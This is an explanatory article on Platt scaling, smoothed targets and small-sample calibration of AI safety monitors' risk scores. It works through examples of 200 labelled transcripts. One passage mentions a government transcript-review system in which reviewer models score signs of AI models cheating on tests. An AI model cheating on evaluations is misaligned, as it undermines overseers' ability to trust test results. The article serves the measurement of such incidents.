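# Platt's smoothed targets and small-sample estimates of AI risk

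## What does it mean for an AI's stated probability of an incident to be calibrated?

Platt scaling turns a classifier's raw score into a probability. Platt (1999) introduced it for support vector machines, which output a distance from a dividing boundary rather than a probability. The method fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to a set of labelled examples. In its original form, it first moves the labels 1 and 0 slightly towards 0.5, an adjustment called smoothing, and it moves them further when there are fewer examples. Researchers now fit Platt's curve to the risk scores of AI safety monitors, where there can be very few unsafe examples.

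In a typical case, a developer tests a new model on a few hundred conversations or agent tasks. People read the transcripts, label each one safe or unsafe, and find one or two incidents, which are unsafe outcomes of the kind the test counts, such as a harmful answer or a forbidden action. A model also estimates the probability that each transcript is unsafe. The developer wants to know how often incidents will happen and how far to trust that model's probabilities on transcripts nobody has read.

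Counts this small occur in published work. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda split Anthropic's governing document for its Claude models into 205 testable rules. They had an auditing agent build adversarial conversations around the rules, then checked the suspicious transcripts against the document. The violation rate was 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, or four transcripts out of about 200 for the later model. One more violation would have raised that model's rate to 2.4%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.5%.

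### Where the number comes from

A stated probability is one that a model gives, in words or through its output scores, for an event such as its own response being unsafe. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, which might write "5%". A language model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so a developer can pose the question as multiple choice and read off the probability of the option that means "unsafe". Hu (2026) recorded both kinds in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for AI content moderators. Option A flags the content and option B does not, and the probability of a flag is option A's token probability after the two are rescaled to add up to 1. In the same reply, the model writes a confidence from 1 to 10, which Hu rescales to run from 0 to 1. For one model, gpt-5.4-mini, only the written confidence was available, because the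 provider's interface hides the token probabilities.

The two readings can differ a lot, and a token probability also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether the written probability or the token score was better calibrated. Their questions were general-knowledge and exam items, not safety judgements, but the token probability of a safety judgement also depends on the preceding text.

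Many safety evaluations use a judge, a model that reads and grades another model's transcript. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes such a system, built by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre. Three reviewer models each give any sign of cheating on a test a confidence from 1 to 10, the system averages these scores, and CAISI reports detections that average 5 or more. A 5 on this scale doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of cheating. A cut-off works as long as suspicious transcripts score higher than innocent ones, but converting the scores into probabilities requires comparing them with labelled cases.

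### The risk of one case and the base rate

The phrase "the probability of an incident" can refer to two quantities. One is the risk of a particular case. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines this risk for a response that a model is still writing as the probability that, if the model continues from this prompt and the text so far, a safety judge will mark the complete response unsafe. The paper estimates it by sampling 16 continuations and counting the unsafe share, which is a small sample for a rare event. The estimate can only be a multiple of 6.25%, and a case with a true risk of 1% has an 85% chance (0.99 to the 16th power) of showing no unsafe continuation. Once a transcript is finished, there are no continuations left to sample. The response is already either safe or unsafe, and the probability describes how much a judge can tell from reading it.

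The other quantity is the base rate, the share of all cases that are incidents. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates this kind of quantity, a model's overall failure rate, by combining an imperfect AI judge's verdicts with scarce human labels. That rate describes the model as a whole and does not identify which responses are dangerous.

The base rate is the average risk across cases, so it doesn't show how the risk is spread. A base rate of 1% could mean that every case carries a 1% risk, or that one case in fifty carries a 50% risk and the rest carry none. The difference matters to the developer, because in the second situation a reviewer could catch every incident by reading only the risky 2% of transcripts. The base rate also depends on the set of cases. About half the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful because Hu deliberately balanced harmful and benign items,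 so that proportion is not evidence of how much content on a real platform is harmful.

### Calibration

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the event happens. For example, about 5% of the transcripts given a 5% probability of being unsafe should turn out to be unsafe. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues write this as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s for every value s, where f(X) is the stated probability for case X and Y = + means that the event happened (*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, 2021). The idea comes from weather forecasting. An 80% chance of rain is wrong if, over a long run of days with that forecast, it rains on many more or many fewer than 80% of them, so a single dry day does not make the forecast wrong.

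Checking calibration for rare incidents takes a very long run of transcripts. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability of an incident to each of 100 transcripts and is perfectly calibrated. The chance that none of the 100 contains an incident is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 37%, so a developer who sees no incidents has learned little about whether the 1% was right.

A calibrated probability can also be uninformative. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that a model which states the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which case to worry about. Their own experiment produced something close to this. They compared several ways of scoring whether a small language model had answered a question correctly, using expected calibration error, which groups cases by stated probability and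 averages the gap between the stated and observed frequency. The confidence that the model wrote alongside its answer had an error of 0.07 but was barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations had an error of 0.22 but ranked the answers best of all the methods. Fitting a rising curve to the scores afterwards can repair a calibration error of 0.22, but it can't repair a bad ranking because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

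Developers seldom publish what an outsider would need to check any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports on nine recent models or model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks and none gives calibration. (They offer this as an illustration and not as a full survey.)

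### Log loss and log-odds

Calibration is a property of many cases together, but fitting a correction requires a penalty for each case. Platt scaling uses log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If the stated probability of an incident is 5%, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when the transcript is safe and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is unsafe.

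Log loss is a proper score, which means that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If the true risk is 5%, stating 5% has an expected loss of 0.199, compared with 0.240 for stating 1% and 0.292 for stating 20%. Stating 0% makes the expected loss infinite, because one case in twenty will be an incident to which the forecast assigned no probability. Silva Filho and colleagues note that a single such case makes the loss infinite for a whole dataset, so an estimate of exactly zero is a technical problem whether or not anyone believes it.

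A lower average log loss does not prove better calibration, since it can also come from distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones better. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, makes the same point about the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between probability and outcome.

Log-odds express a probability p on a different scale, as ln(p/(1−p)), so 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −2.94, 1% becomes −4.60 and 0.1% becomes −6.91. Small probabilities that look almost identical on the ordinary scale are far apart on this one. The step from 1% to 0.1% is as large as the step from 50% to 9%, and a probability of zero has log-odds of negative infinity.

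### Platt's curve

Let f be the raw score of a case. Platt scaling turns it into a probability with

p = 1/(1 + exp(A f + B)).

The log-odds of p are then −(A f + B), a straight line in f. If higher scores mean more danger, A is negative. The developer takes a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training the scorer, and picks the A and B that give the lowest total log loss on it. (Platt's original recipe replaces the labels with smoothed targets at this step.)

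When the score is itself a stated probability, it makes sense to let f be its log-odds. With A = −1 and B = 0, the curve then returns the original probability, so it can leave a calibrated model's probabilities unchanged. If f is the probability itself, no choice of A and B does this, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the curve will worsen the calibration of an already calibrated classifier.

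On the log-odds scale, the parameters A and B correct different errors. If a model overstates risk across the board, setting A to −1 and B to 1.56 divides all odds by 4.75, so a stated 20% becomes 5% and a stated 50% becomes 17%. Setting A to −0.5 and B to 0 instead corrects a model that is overconfident in both directions. This halves every log-odds and moves probabilities towards 50%, so a stated 1% becomes 9%.

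*NEXUS* (2026) uses Platt scaling in a safety system that screens the actions of tool-using AI agents. The scaling cut the expected calibration error of the system's unsafe-action scores from 0.085 to 0.013. *NEXUS* treats its plot of stated against observed rates as a qualitative check because the plot uses only 128 held-out examples in 15 groups. That averages fewer than nine examples per group, too few to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one.

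### Laplace's rule

The oldest answer to the problem of small counts comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. If an event happened k times in n trials, the raw estimate of its rate is k/n. Laplace's rule is to use (k+1)/(n+2) instead.

The rule follows from assuming a particular prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible values of the rate before seeing any data. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. Laplace's prior is uniform, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If the true rate is r, a particular sequence with k events and n−k non-events has probability r^k (1−r)^(n−k), so the posterior is proportional to that expression. The posterior mean, which is the average of r under the posterior, is the integral of r^(k+1) (1−r)^(n−k) from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of r^k (1−r)^(n−k) over the same range. These integrals are (k+1)!(n−k)!/(n+2)!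 and k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and their ratio is (k+1)/(n+2).

Laplace's rule adds one imagined incident and one imagined non-incident to the record, then takes the ordinary rate. With 1 incident in 8 tests, the raw rate is 12.5% and Laplace's estimate is 2/10, or 20%. With no incidents in 8 tests, the estimate is 10% instead of zero. The two imagined cases pull the estimate toward 50% with the weight of two observations. They matter a great deal after 8 tests and hardly at all after 8,000, unless the event is so rare that the one imagined incident outnumbers the real ones.

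Whether a uniform prior is sensible depends on what one already knew. It assigns the same probability to an incident rate between 90% and 91% as to one between 0% and 1%, which few developers would believe about a model that has been through safety training. Laplace applied his rule of succession to tomorrow's sunrise, using a record of 5,000 years of unbroken sunrises, and added that anyone who understands what makes the sun rise should be far more confident than the result.

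### Two hundred transcripts

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer has 200 transcripts, and human reviewers have labelled 2 of them unsafe. An AI judge read all 200 without seeing the labels and flagged 4, including both of the unsafe ones.

| Group | Transcripts | Unsafe | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Flagged by the judge | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 196 | 0 | 0% |

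The 1% is the base rate in the evaluation. The 50% is the estimated case risk for a new transcript that the judge flags, and the 0% is the estimate for one that it passes. Platt's curve with plain labels gives the same figures. If f is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the curve's two parameters can match the two group rates exactly, although the fit reaches 0% only as B grows without limit.

All three of these estimates are uncertain. The 50% is based on four transcripts. The 0% implies that the judge never misses an unsafe transcript, and one unsafe transcript among the next thousand unflagged ones would make its log loss infinite. Should smoothing change the 1%, the 50% and the 0%, and if so, by how much?

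## Where do Platt's smoothed targets come from?

In the example of 200 transcripts, the plain fit gave unflagged transcripts a risk of 0%, which the curve reaches only as B grows without limit. Platt's original method prevents this by replacing the label 1 with the target (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(N- + 2), where N+ and N- are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the calibration set. For incident data, the positives are the unsafe cases.

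### Scores from a support vector machine

A support vector machine scores a case by its distance from the dividing boundary, and that score has no fixed relation to a probability. Lecture slides on Platt's chapter, which share its title, *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, list reasons for wanting a probability. It lets a user consider how serious different mistakes would be, or combine several classifiers, as a speech recogniser does when it builds words from guesses about single sounds.

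Earlier researchers had fitted a bell curve to the scores of each class and then applied Bayes' rule. Real scores were often not bell-shaped, and two bell curves of different widths can produce a probability that falls as the score rises. Platt saw that the scores of each class looked roughly exponential. If the density of positive scores at a score f is proportional to exp(af) and that of negative scores to exp(−bf), their ratio is a constant times exp((a+b)f). The log-odds are then a straight line in f, as they are in Platt's curve.

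The next problem was finding examples to fit the curve on. Training a support vector machine pushes many of the training examples to scores of exactly +1 or −1, and new cases do not cluster there in the same way. The slides describe two practical remedies. One is to keep 30% of the examples out of training and fit the curve on those. The other is cross-validation, which splits the data into three parts and scores each part with a machine trained on the other two.

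Both remedies leave few examples of a rare class. If a developer had 200 labelled transcripts, 2 of them unsafe, and held out 60 at random, there would be a 49% chance that the 60 contained no unsafe transcript. With an AI judge that never trained on the transcripts, all 200 can go into the calibration set, but it would still contain only 2 unsafe transcripts.

### When the scores separate the classes

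Suppose a judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10. The two unsafe ones get 8 and 9, and no safe one gets more than 6. Any curve that rises from low to high between 6 and 8 fits these labels well. If the curve is centred at 7 and has steepness k, a transcript with score f has probability 1/(1 + exp(−k(f − 7))) of being unsafe. For a score of 8, this is 73% with k = 1 and 99.3% with k = 5. With k = 20, it is within about two in a billion of 100%. The log loss on the calibration set keeps falling towards zero as k increases, so no finite k minimises it.

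Statisticians call this situation separation. In practice the software stops at some large value of k, so the estimated risk depends on its stopping rule. With k = 100, a new transcript that scores 6.9 gets a risk of 0.005% and one that scores 7.1 gets 99.995%, although the calibration set contains nothing between 6 and 8. Separation is more likely when there are few incidents, because only those few have to score above all the safe cases. *Instance-based Label Smoothing for Better Classifier Calibration* (Abdelrahman, 2020) treats separation as an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new data.

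A curve can also be too steep when the classes overlap. Pärtel (2019), in *Märgendite silumine klassifikaatorite logistilisel kalibreerimisel*, an Estonian thesis on label smoothing in calibration, drew 10 positive and 10 negative points from two overlapping bell curves and fitted Platt's curve to them with and without smoothing. The curve with plain labels was visibly steeper. (That is one small sample, chosen as an illustration.)

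Smoothed targets remove the reward for endless steepness. For a case with target t and fitted probability p, the loss is

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = t. If t is 0.75, the loss is 0.56 at p = 0.75, 1.16 at p = 0.99 and 2.30 at p = 0.9999, and it keeps growing as p approaches 1. With an unsmoothed label of 1, the second term disappears and the loss shrinks towards zero as p rises.

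For example, suppose a judge flags the two unsafe transcripts and nothing else, so that f is 1 for those two and 0 for the rest. With plain labels, the fitted A and B grow without bound in magnitude. Platt's targets are 0.75 for the flagged transcripts and 0.005 for the others, and the curve fits both exactly when A = −6.39 and B = 5.29.

Because the parameters are finite, the probabilities are also never exactly 0 or 1, so no test case can make the log loss infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, consider this an advantage over isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve of any shape and can output exact zeros. They calibrated six kinds of classifier on 1,000 examples from a census dataset. On the test set, isotonic regression gave an infinite log loss for all six, while Platt's method gave losses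 between 0.49 and 0.55. A reviewer of their paper suggested fixing isotonic regression by adding two dummy examples, one with an infinitely high score and the label 0, and the other with an infinitely low score and the label 1.

A new case with a more extreme score than the calibration examples can still get a probability above the upper target or below the lower one, because the targets don't limit the curve's output.

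### Laplace's rule inside each class

Any targets strictly between 0 and 1 would keep the parameters finite, so the need for finite parameters doesn't explain Platt's particular formulas. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), which follows Platt's description closely, explains the targets as an "out-of-sample model", meaning a model of cases outside the calibration set. According to *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018), the targets follow from applying Bayes' rule to such a model with a uniform prior over the labels.

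Both formulas can be reconstructed from that summary. Take the positive class first, and let q be the probability that a new case resembling the observed positives would also be positive. The calibration set contains N+ positives, and the argument treats them as N+ successes in N+ trials. With a uniform prior on q, Laplace's rule applies with both k and n equal to N+, and it gives

(N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2).

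For the negative class, let r be the probability that a new case resembling the observed negatives would be positive. The record has no positives in N- trials. Laplace's rule with k = 0 and n = N- gives

1/(N- + 2).

The targets are simpler as odds. The upper target corresponds to odds of N+ + 1 to 1 that a positive label would hold for a new case, and the lower target to odds of N- + 1 to 1 that a negative label would. With two incidents, the odds that an unsafe label would hold are 3 to 1.

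The target (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) is the posterior mean under a uniform prior on q. Programmers sometimes describe the targets in their code as MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimates, meaning the values at which the posterior is highest. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to q^N+, which is highest at q = 1, so the MAP estimate would be the plain label 1, with no smoothing. The target is the MAP estimate under a different prior, proportional to q(1−q), which favours values of q near one half.

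The weakest step in the argument is counting the N+ positives as N+ successful trials. A similar case that turned out safe would have been counted in the other class, so these trials could never include a failure. The count therefore gives no direct evidence of how often cases with the same score have different labels. It also doesn't reflect the quality of the labels or how well the scores separate the classes. Two unsafe transcripts each get a target of 0.75 whether one reviewer glanced at them or five reviewers agreed, and whether they scored far above the safe transcripts or in the middle of them. The argument justifies more caution when a class is small, but the exact amount depends on a prior chosen for convenience.

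The same two numbers can also be derived without a prior. Vovk and colleagues propose Venn–Abers prediction, which fits the isotonic step curve twice for each new case, once with the case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. Suppose the new case scores below all N- negatives, and every positive scores higher still. With the label 0, the curve gives the case a probability of 0. With the label 1, the probability is 1/(N- + 1), because the curve cannot fall as the score rises and so must average the case with all the negatives. Vovk and colleagues combine the two probabilities, p0 and p1, as p1/(1 − p0 + p1), which here is 1/(N- + 2). They prove that this is the lowest probability the method can give with a single calibration set, and that the highest is (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2).

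### Doubt about labels and the frequency of incidents

Laplace's rule answers three different questions about 200 transcripts with 2 incidents.

| Question | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would another case like the unsafe ones be unsafe? | 2 of 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Would another case like the safe ones be unsafe? | 0 of 198 | 1/200 = 0.005 |
| What share of all cases is unsafe? | 2 of 200 | 3/202 = 0.015 |

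Platt's targets are the first two estimates. Each reflects doubt about the labels in one class, and neither estimates the base rate. If the evaluation doubles in size and finds 4 incidents in 400 transcripts, the targets move to 0.833 and 0.0025, while Laplace's estimate of the base rate falls from 1.5% to 1.2%. With more data at the same incident rate, the targets would approach 1 and 0, and Laplace's estimate would approach 1%.

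When an evaluation finds no incidents, every transcript has the same Platt target, 1/(N- + 2), which is also Laplace's estimate of the base rate. A curve fitted to these identical targets gives that value to every case.

Platt's smoothed targets do not correct the base rate, though published descriptions sometimes suggest that they do. *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* (2020), for example, introduces them as a "Bayesian prior correction" that accounts for class imbalance. The description is understandable, since the formulas do treat a small class differently from a large one. But suppose a developer fits the curve on an enriched set with 100 unsafe and 100 safe transcripts, while only 1% of real conversations are unsafe. The targets are 0.990 for unsafe transcripts and 0.010 for safe ones, and neither depends on that 1%. If each class has the same score distribution in both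 settings, the developer has to correct for the difference in base rates separately, by lowering all log-odds by 4.6.

### The corrections of 2007

The pseudo-code Platt published with the method had several faults. In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) kept the smoothed targets but replaced the procedure that searches for A and B.

They first proved that the total loss is a convex function of the two parameters, so a search cannot get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. If at least two scores differ, there is only one lowest point. Their convergence proof also shows that the loss grows without limit as the parameters go to infinity, so the lowest point is at finite values. That step needs targets strictly between 0 and 1. It fails with plain labels and separated classes, for the reason already described.

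Platt's search adjusted a damping factor, dividing it by ten after a successful step and multiplying it by ten after a failed one. Lin and colleagues point out that this rule may never reach the lowest loss. They used Newton's method instead, which chooses each step from the slope and curvature of the loss, and they halved any step that did not lower the loss enough.

They also found a bug in the pseudo-code's loop that adds up the loss. The loop should compare each fitted probability with the target of its own example, but it used the last example's target for all of them. In a set of 200 transcripts whose last transcript was safe, the loop would have treated the two unsafe transcripts as safe when it checked whether a step had improved the fit.

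The remaining faults came from computer arithmetic. Exponentials of large numbers can overflow, exceeding the largest number a computer can store. Subtracting a probability close to 1 from 1 can also lose all the meaningful digits. With A = −64, B = 0 and a score of 1, the true value of 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10^−28, but double-precision arithmetic returns zero. The next step in the pseudo-code was to take the logarithm of this value, and it used −200 for the logarithm of zero. Lin and colleagues rewrote the formulas so this subtraction never occurs.

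They fixed the bug in Platt's version and ran both procedures on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On the first dataset, both reached the same loss without overflow errors. On the second, Platt's version averaged 589 overflow errors per problem and ended with a slightly higher loss, 158.62 against 157.83.

Their code contains both uses of Laplace's rule. It fits the curve to Platt's targets, but it starts the search at A = 0 and B = ln((N- + 1)/(N+ + 1)). These values give every case the probability (N+ + 1)/(N+ + N- + 2), which is Laplace's estimate of the base rate. For 2 incidents in 200 transcripts, the search starts with a probability of 3/202 for every transcript, then adjusts A and B to fit targets of 0.75 for the incidents and 0.005 for the other transcripts. Because the loss has a single lowest point, the starting values do not affect the final curve.

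### Software with and without the targets

LIBSVM, a widely used library for support vector machines, has included Lin and colleagues' procedure since version 2.6, so it uses smoothed targets to produce its probabilities. The sigmoid option in scikit-learn's calibration tools also applies the targets automatically.

Sample weights can undo much of the smoothing in scikit-learn, which sets N+ and N- to the sum of the weights in each class. If a developer gives each of two unsafe transcripts a weight of 99 to balance them against 198 safe ones, N+ becomes 198 and the upper target rises from 0.75 to 0.995, although there are still only two unsafe transcripts. Scikit-learn's temperature scaling, a related method that multiplies all log-odds by one fitted number, uses unsmoothed labels.

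Many researchers who implement Platt scaling themselves leave out the smoothed targets. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes that this is common, names two earlier papers that did so, and also keeps the labels at 0 and 1. *Credit scoring using neural networks and SURE posterior probability calibration* (2021) presents Platt scaling as an ordinary logistic regression on labels of 0 and 1 and doesn't mention smoothing. Textbook treatments tend to present the targets as an addition to the method. Silva Filho and colleagues describe them separately from the curve, as a technique against overfitting, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent tutorial, says the labels "can be softened".

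Readers therefore can't tell from the name "Platt scaling" which targets a developer used. The choice hardly matters with thousands of examples in each class, but with two unsafe transcripts, the target for each of them is either 1 or 0.75. An evaluation report should state which targets the developer used and how many incidents were in the calibration set.

### Label smoothing by a fixed amount

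Developers also smooth labels when they train neural networks, but usually by a constant amount, however many examples there are. For instance, Pärtel describes replacing 0 with 0.02 and 1 with 0.98, which allows a 2% chance that each label is wrong.

The doubt Platt assigns to each label depends on the number of examples in its class: 25% for 2 examples, 2% for 48 and 0.01% for 10,000. Abdelrahman notes that the adjustment tends to zero as the dataset grows, so the fit approaches the one plain labels would give. In *Better Boosting with Bandits*, where examples arrive in small batches, the program keeps running counts of both classes, so the targets move closer to 0 and 1 as more examples arrive.

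The two kinds of smoothing suit different sorts of error. If reviewers mislabel 2% of transcripts, they will also mislabel 2% of the next ten thousand, so a fixed amount of smoothing is a reasonable way to stop a network from learning their mistakes with full confidence. Platt's targets address a shortage of examples, which more data would fix.

Smoothing by a fixed amount is a poor choice for estimating rare risks. If a group of cases has a true risk of 0.1% and the labels are accurate, smoothing by 0.02 makes the average target about 2.1%. A flexible model trained on those targets will approach 2.1%, about 21 times the true risk, however much data it gets. In a small evaluation with two real incidents and 198 safe transcripts, a fixed target of 0.02 for each safe transcript adds the equivalent of almost four incidents. Platt's target for safe transcripts is 0.005 in this case, which adds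 0.99 of an incident, and the total stays below one however many safe transcripts there are.

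## Which risk estimates do the smoothed targets raise, and which do they lower?

In the 200-transcript example, Platt's targets add almost one incident across the 198 safe transcripts. They also remove half an incident, because each of the two unsafe transcripts counts as only 0.75. Compared with plain labels, the targets therefore raise the risk estimate for a group of mostly safe transcripts and lower it for a group of mostly unsafe ones.

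The formulas below for the effect of Platt's targets are original derivations, although some closely resemble published results. In them, n is the number of cases in the calibration set and k is the number of incidents, so the upper target is t+ = (k+1)/(k+2) and the lower target is t− = 1/(n−k+2).

### The crossover rate

Suppose a developer groups transcripts by score and lets each group have its own risk estimate. This is the most flexible kind of fit, and Silva Filho and colleagues' survey *Classifier Calibration* describes it under the name empirical binning. If a share p of a group is unsafe, the group's average target is

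q = p t+ + (1−p) t−.

The log loss is lowest when the group's estimate equals this average. With plain labels, the estimate would be p, so smoothing changes it from p to q.

One value of p stays the same. Setting q = p and solving gives p = t−/(1 − t+ + t−). Since 1 − t+ is 1/(k+2) and t− is 1/(n−k+2), this simplifies to

p = (k+2)/(n+4).

Smoothing raises every risk below the crossover rate and lowers every risk above it. The crossover rate is the share of incidents in the record after adding two imagined incidents and two imagined safe cases, whereas Laplace's rule adds one of each. When fewer than half the cases are incidents, the crossover rate is higher than both the raw rate and Laplace's estimate.

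Smoothing also moves every risk the same fraction of the way towards the crossover rate. That fraction is 1/(k+2) + 1/(n−k+2), or 25.5% for 2 incidents in 200 cases and 10.5% for 8. With 2 incidents in 200, the crossover rate is 4/204, or 1.96%, and a flexible fit changes other risks as follows.

| Risk before smoothing | Risk after smoothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.501% | 501 |
| 0.1% | 0.57% | 5.7 |
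| 1% | 1.245% | 1.2 |
| 1.96% | 1.96% | 1 |
| 20% | 15.4% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 67.6% | 0.75 |

Relative to the true risk, smoothing can overstate a low risk far more than it can understate a high one. The estimate of a high risk is too low by at most a fraction 1/(k+2) of its value, which is a quarter here. The estimate of a low risk can be too high by any factor, because a flexible fit never gives an estimate below t−, however small the true risk is.

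In a real evaluation, p is the share of a group's sampled cases that were unsafe, which can be far from the group's true risk. The table shows how smoothing changes that share, but it does not include sampling error.

### Undoing the smoothing

The same formula describes data in which some labels have flipped at random, which Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If positive labels flip with probability a and negative labels with probability b, a case with true risk p has a positive label with probability (1−a)p + b(1−p). Platt's targets match this with a = 1/(k+2) and b = 1/(n−k+2). For a flexible fit to the 200 transcripts, the targets have the same average effect as mislabelling a quarter of the unsafe transcripts and one in 200 of the safe ones.

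Menon and colleagues also give the inverse, which for Platt's targets is

p = (q − t−)/(t+ − t−).

For example, a smoothed estimate of 15.4% becomes (0.154 − 0.005)/(0.75 − 0.005), or 20%.

Epidemiologists have used a formula of this form, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to the verdicts of AI judges. In that use, a developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled cases, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Platt's targets can be calculated exactly from k and n, so undoing them adds no uncertainty, but it brings back the plain estimates, including any estimate of 0%. The inversion is mainly useful for someone who has only the smoothed probabilities and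 wants the plain estimates.

A developer who blocks outputs above a risk threshold should adjust the threshold to match the smoothed estimates. For example, after smoothing with 2 incidents in 200, an output with a 40% risk has an estimate of 30.3%, so a 40% threshold should move to 30.3%. Menon and colleagues show that when both kinds of label flip equally often, 50% is the only threshold that needs no adjustment. With Platt's targets, the only such threshold is the crossover rate.

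Adjusting a low threshold may not help. If the rule is to release outputs without review when their estimated risk is below 0.1%, no output passes before the adjustment, because a flexible fit gives no estimate below 0.5%. The adjustment raises the threshold to 0.57%, and any group without incidents then passes, whether it contains ten transcripts or 190.

### When Platt's curve only approximates the formula

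Platt's curve has two parameters, so it can't set the estimates for more than two scores independently. If the score takes only two values, such as flagged and not flagged, the curve can match both average targets, and the formula for q is exact. With more values, the shape of the curve also affects the estimates.

*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that Platt's curve has exactly the right shape if the scores of each class follow a bell curve and both bell curves have the same width. Even then, the curve doesn't quite fit the smoothed targets, because the true risk rises from near 0 to near 1 as the score increases, but the average target rises only from t− to t+.

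Duan, Ning and colleagues analysed curves of this kind in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (2021), because health records often contain wrong diagnoses. They proved that four distinct scores are enough to determine the floor, the ceiling and the two ordinary parameters, if the risk depends on the score. So Platt's curve, which has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, can't match the average targets at four or more scores. With three scores, it can match them only by coincidence.

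The best-fitting curve is usually flatter than the curve for the true risks. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions*, which deals with wrong labels in one class, reports that ignoring them generally biases the slope towards zero. A flatter curve raises low risks and lowers high ones, as the formula does, but it can change them by quite different amounts than the formula.

For example, suppose the judge scores the 200 transcripts 0, 1 or 2 instead of flagging them. It gives 150 transcripts a 0, 46 a 1 and 4 a 2. Only two of the 200 transcripts are unsafe, and both scored 2.

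| Score | Transcripts | Unsafe | Average target | Platt's curve with smoothed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 46 | 0 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 37.75% | 26% |

The fitted log-odds must rise by the same amount from a score of 0 to 1 as from 1 to 2. The best fit under this constraint gives the middle group an estimate five times its average target and the lowest group an estimate below t−. The inversion formula would turn the lowest group's 0.19% into −0.4%, which is not a valid probability, so a developer should not apply the formula to a curve fitted to many different scores.

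The shape of the curve can also lower high risk estimates, even without smoothed targets. In the simulations in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, which kept the labels at 0 and 1, the curve severely underestimated the risk for the cases most likely to be positive when its input was the raw probability. Using log-odds as the input largely fixed this. Kull and colleagues show two datasets on which fitting the curve to raw probabilities made both the log loss and the Brier score worse than leaving the probabilities unchanged. If calibrated estimates look too low for the most dangerous cases, a developer should check the input scale before attributing the problem to the smoothed targets.

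### The implied number of incidents

At the lowest loss, the fitted probabilities add up to the same total as the targets, however badly the curve fits individual scores. This is because the derivative of the total loss with respect to B, which Lin and colleagues give as the sum of the differences between targets and fitted probabilities, is zero there. With plain labels, the total is the number of incidents, k. The scikit-learn documentation calls this equality the balance property of logistic regression.

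With smoothed targets, the total is k(k+1)/(k+2) + (n−k)/(n−k+2). This simplifies to

k + 2/(k+2) − 2/(n−k+2).

This total can be read as the number of incidents that the calibrated probabilities imply for the calibration set. Dividing it by n gives the average probability, which the next table compares with other estimates of the base rate for 100 cases. The Jeffreys estimate, (k+0.5)/(n+1), adds half an incident and half a safe case, where Laplace's rule adds one of each. This corresponds to a prior with more weight near 0 and 1.

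| Incidents in 100 | Raw rate | Average with Platt's targets | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.65% | 1.96% | 1.49% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.48% | 2.94% | 2.48% |
| 5 | 5% | 5.27% | 5.88% | 5.45% |

For rare incidents, Laplace's rule adds almost one incident to the implied number, whatever k is, and the Jeffreys estimate adds about half an incident. Platt's targets add less as k grows, from 0.98 of an incident at k = 0 to 0.65 at k = 1 and 0.27 at k = 5. The average of Platt's targets therefore matches Laplace's rule when there are no incidents and is very close to the Jeffreys estimate when there are two.

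The addition also biases the estimate, and averaging over many evaluations doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the true base rate is 1% and a developer repeats a 200-transcript evaluation many times. The raw rate averages 1%, while the average probability with Platt's targets is about 1.28%.

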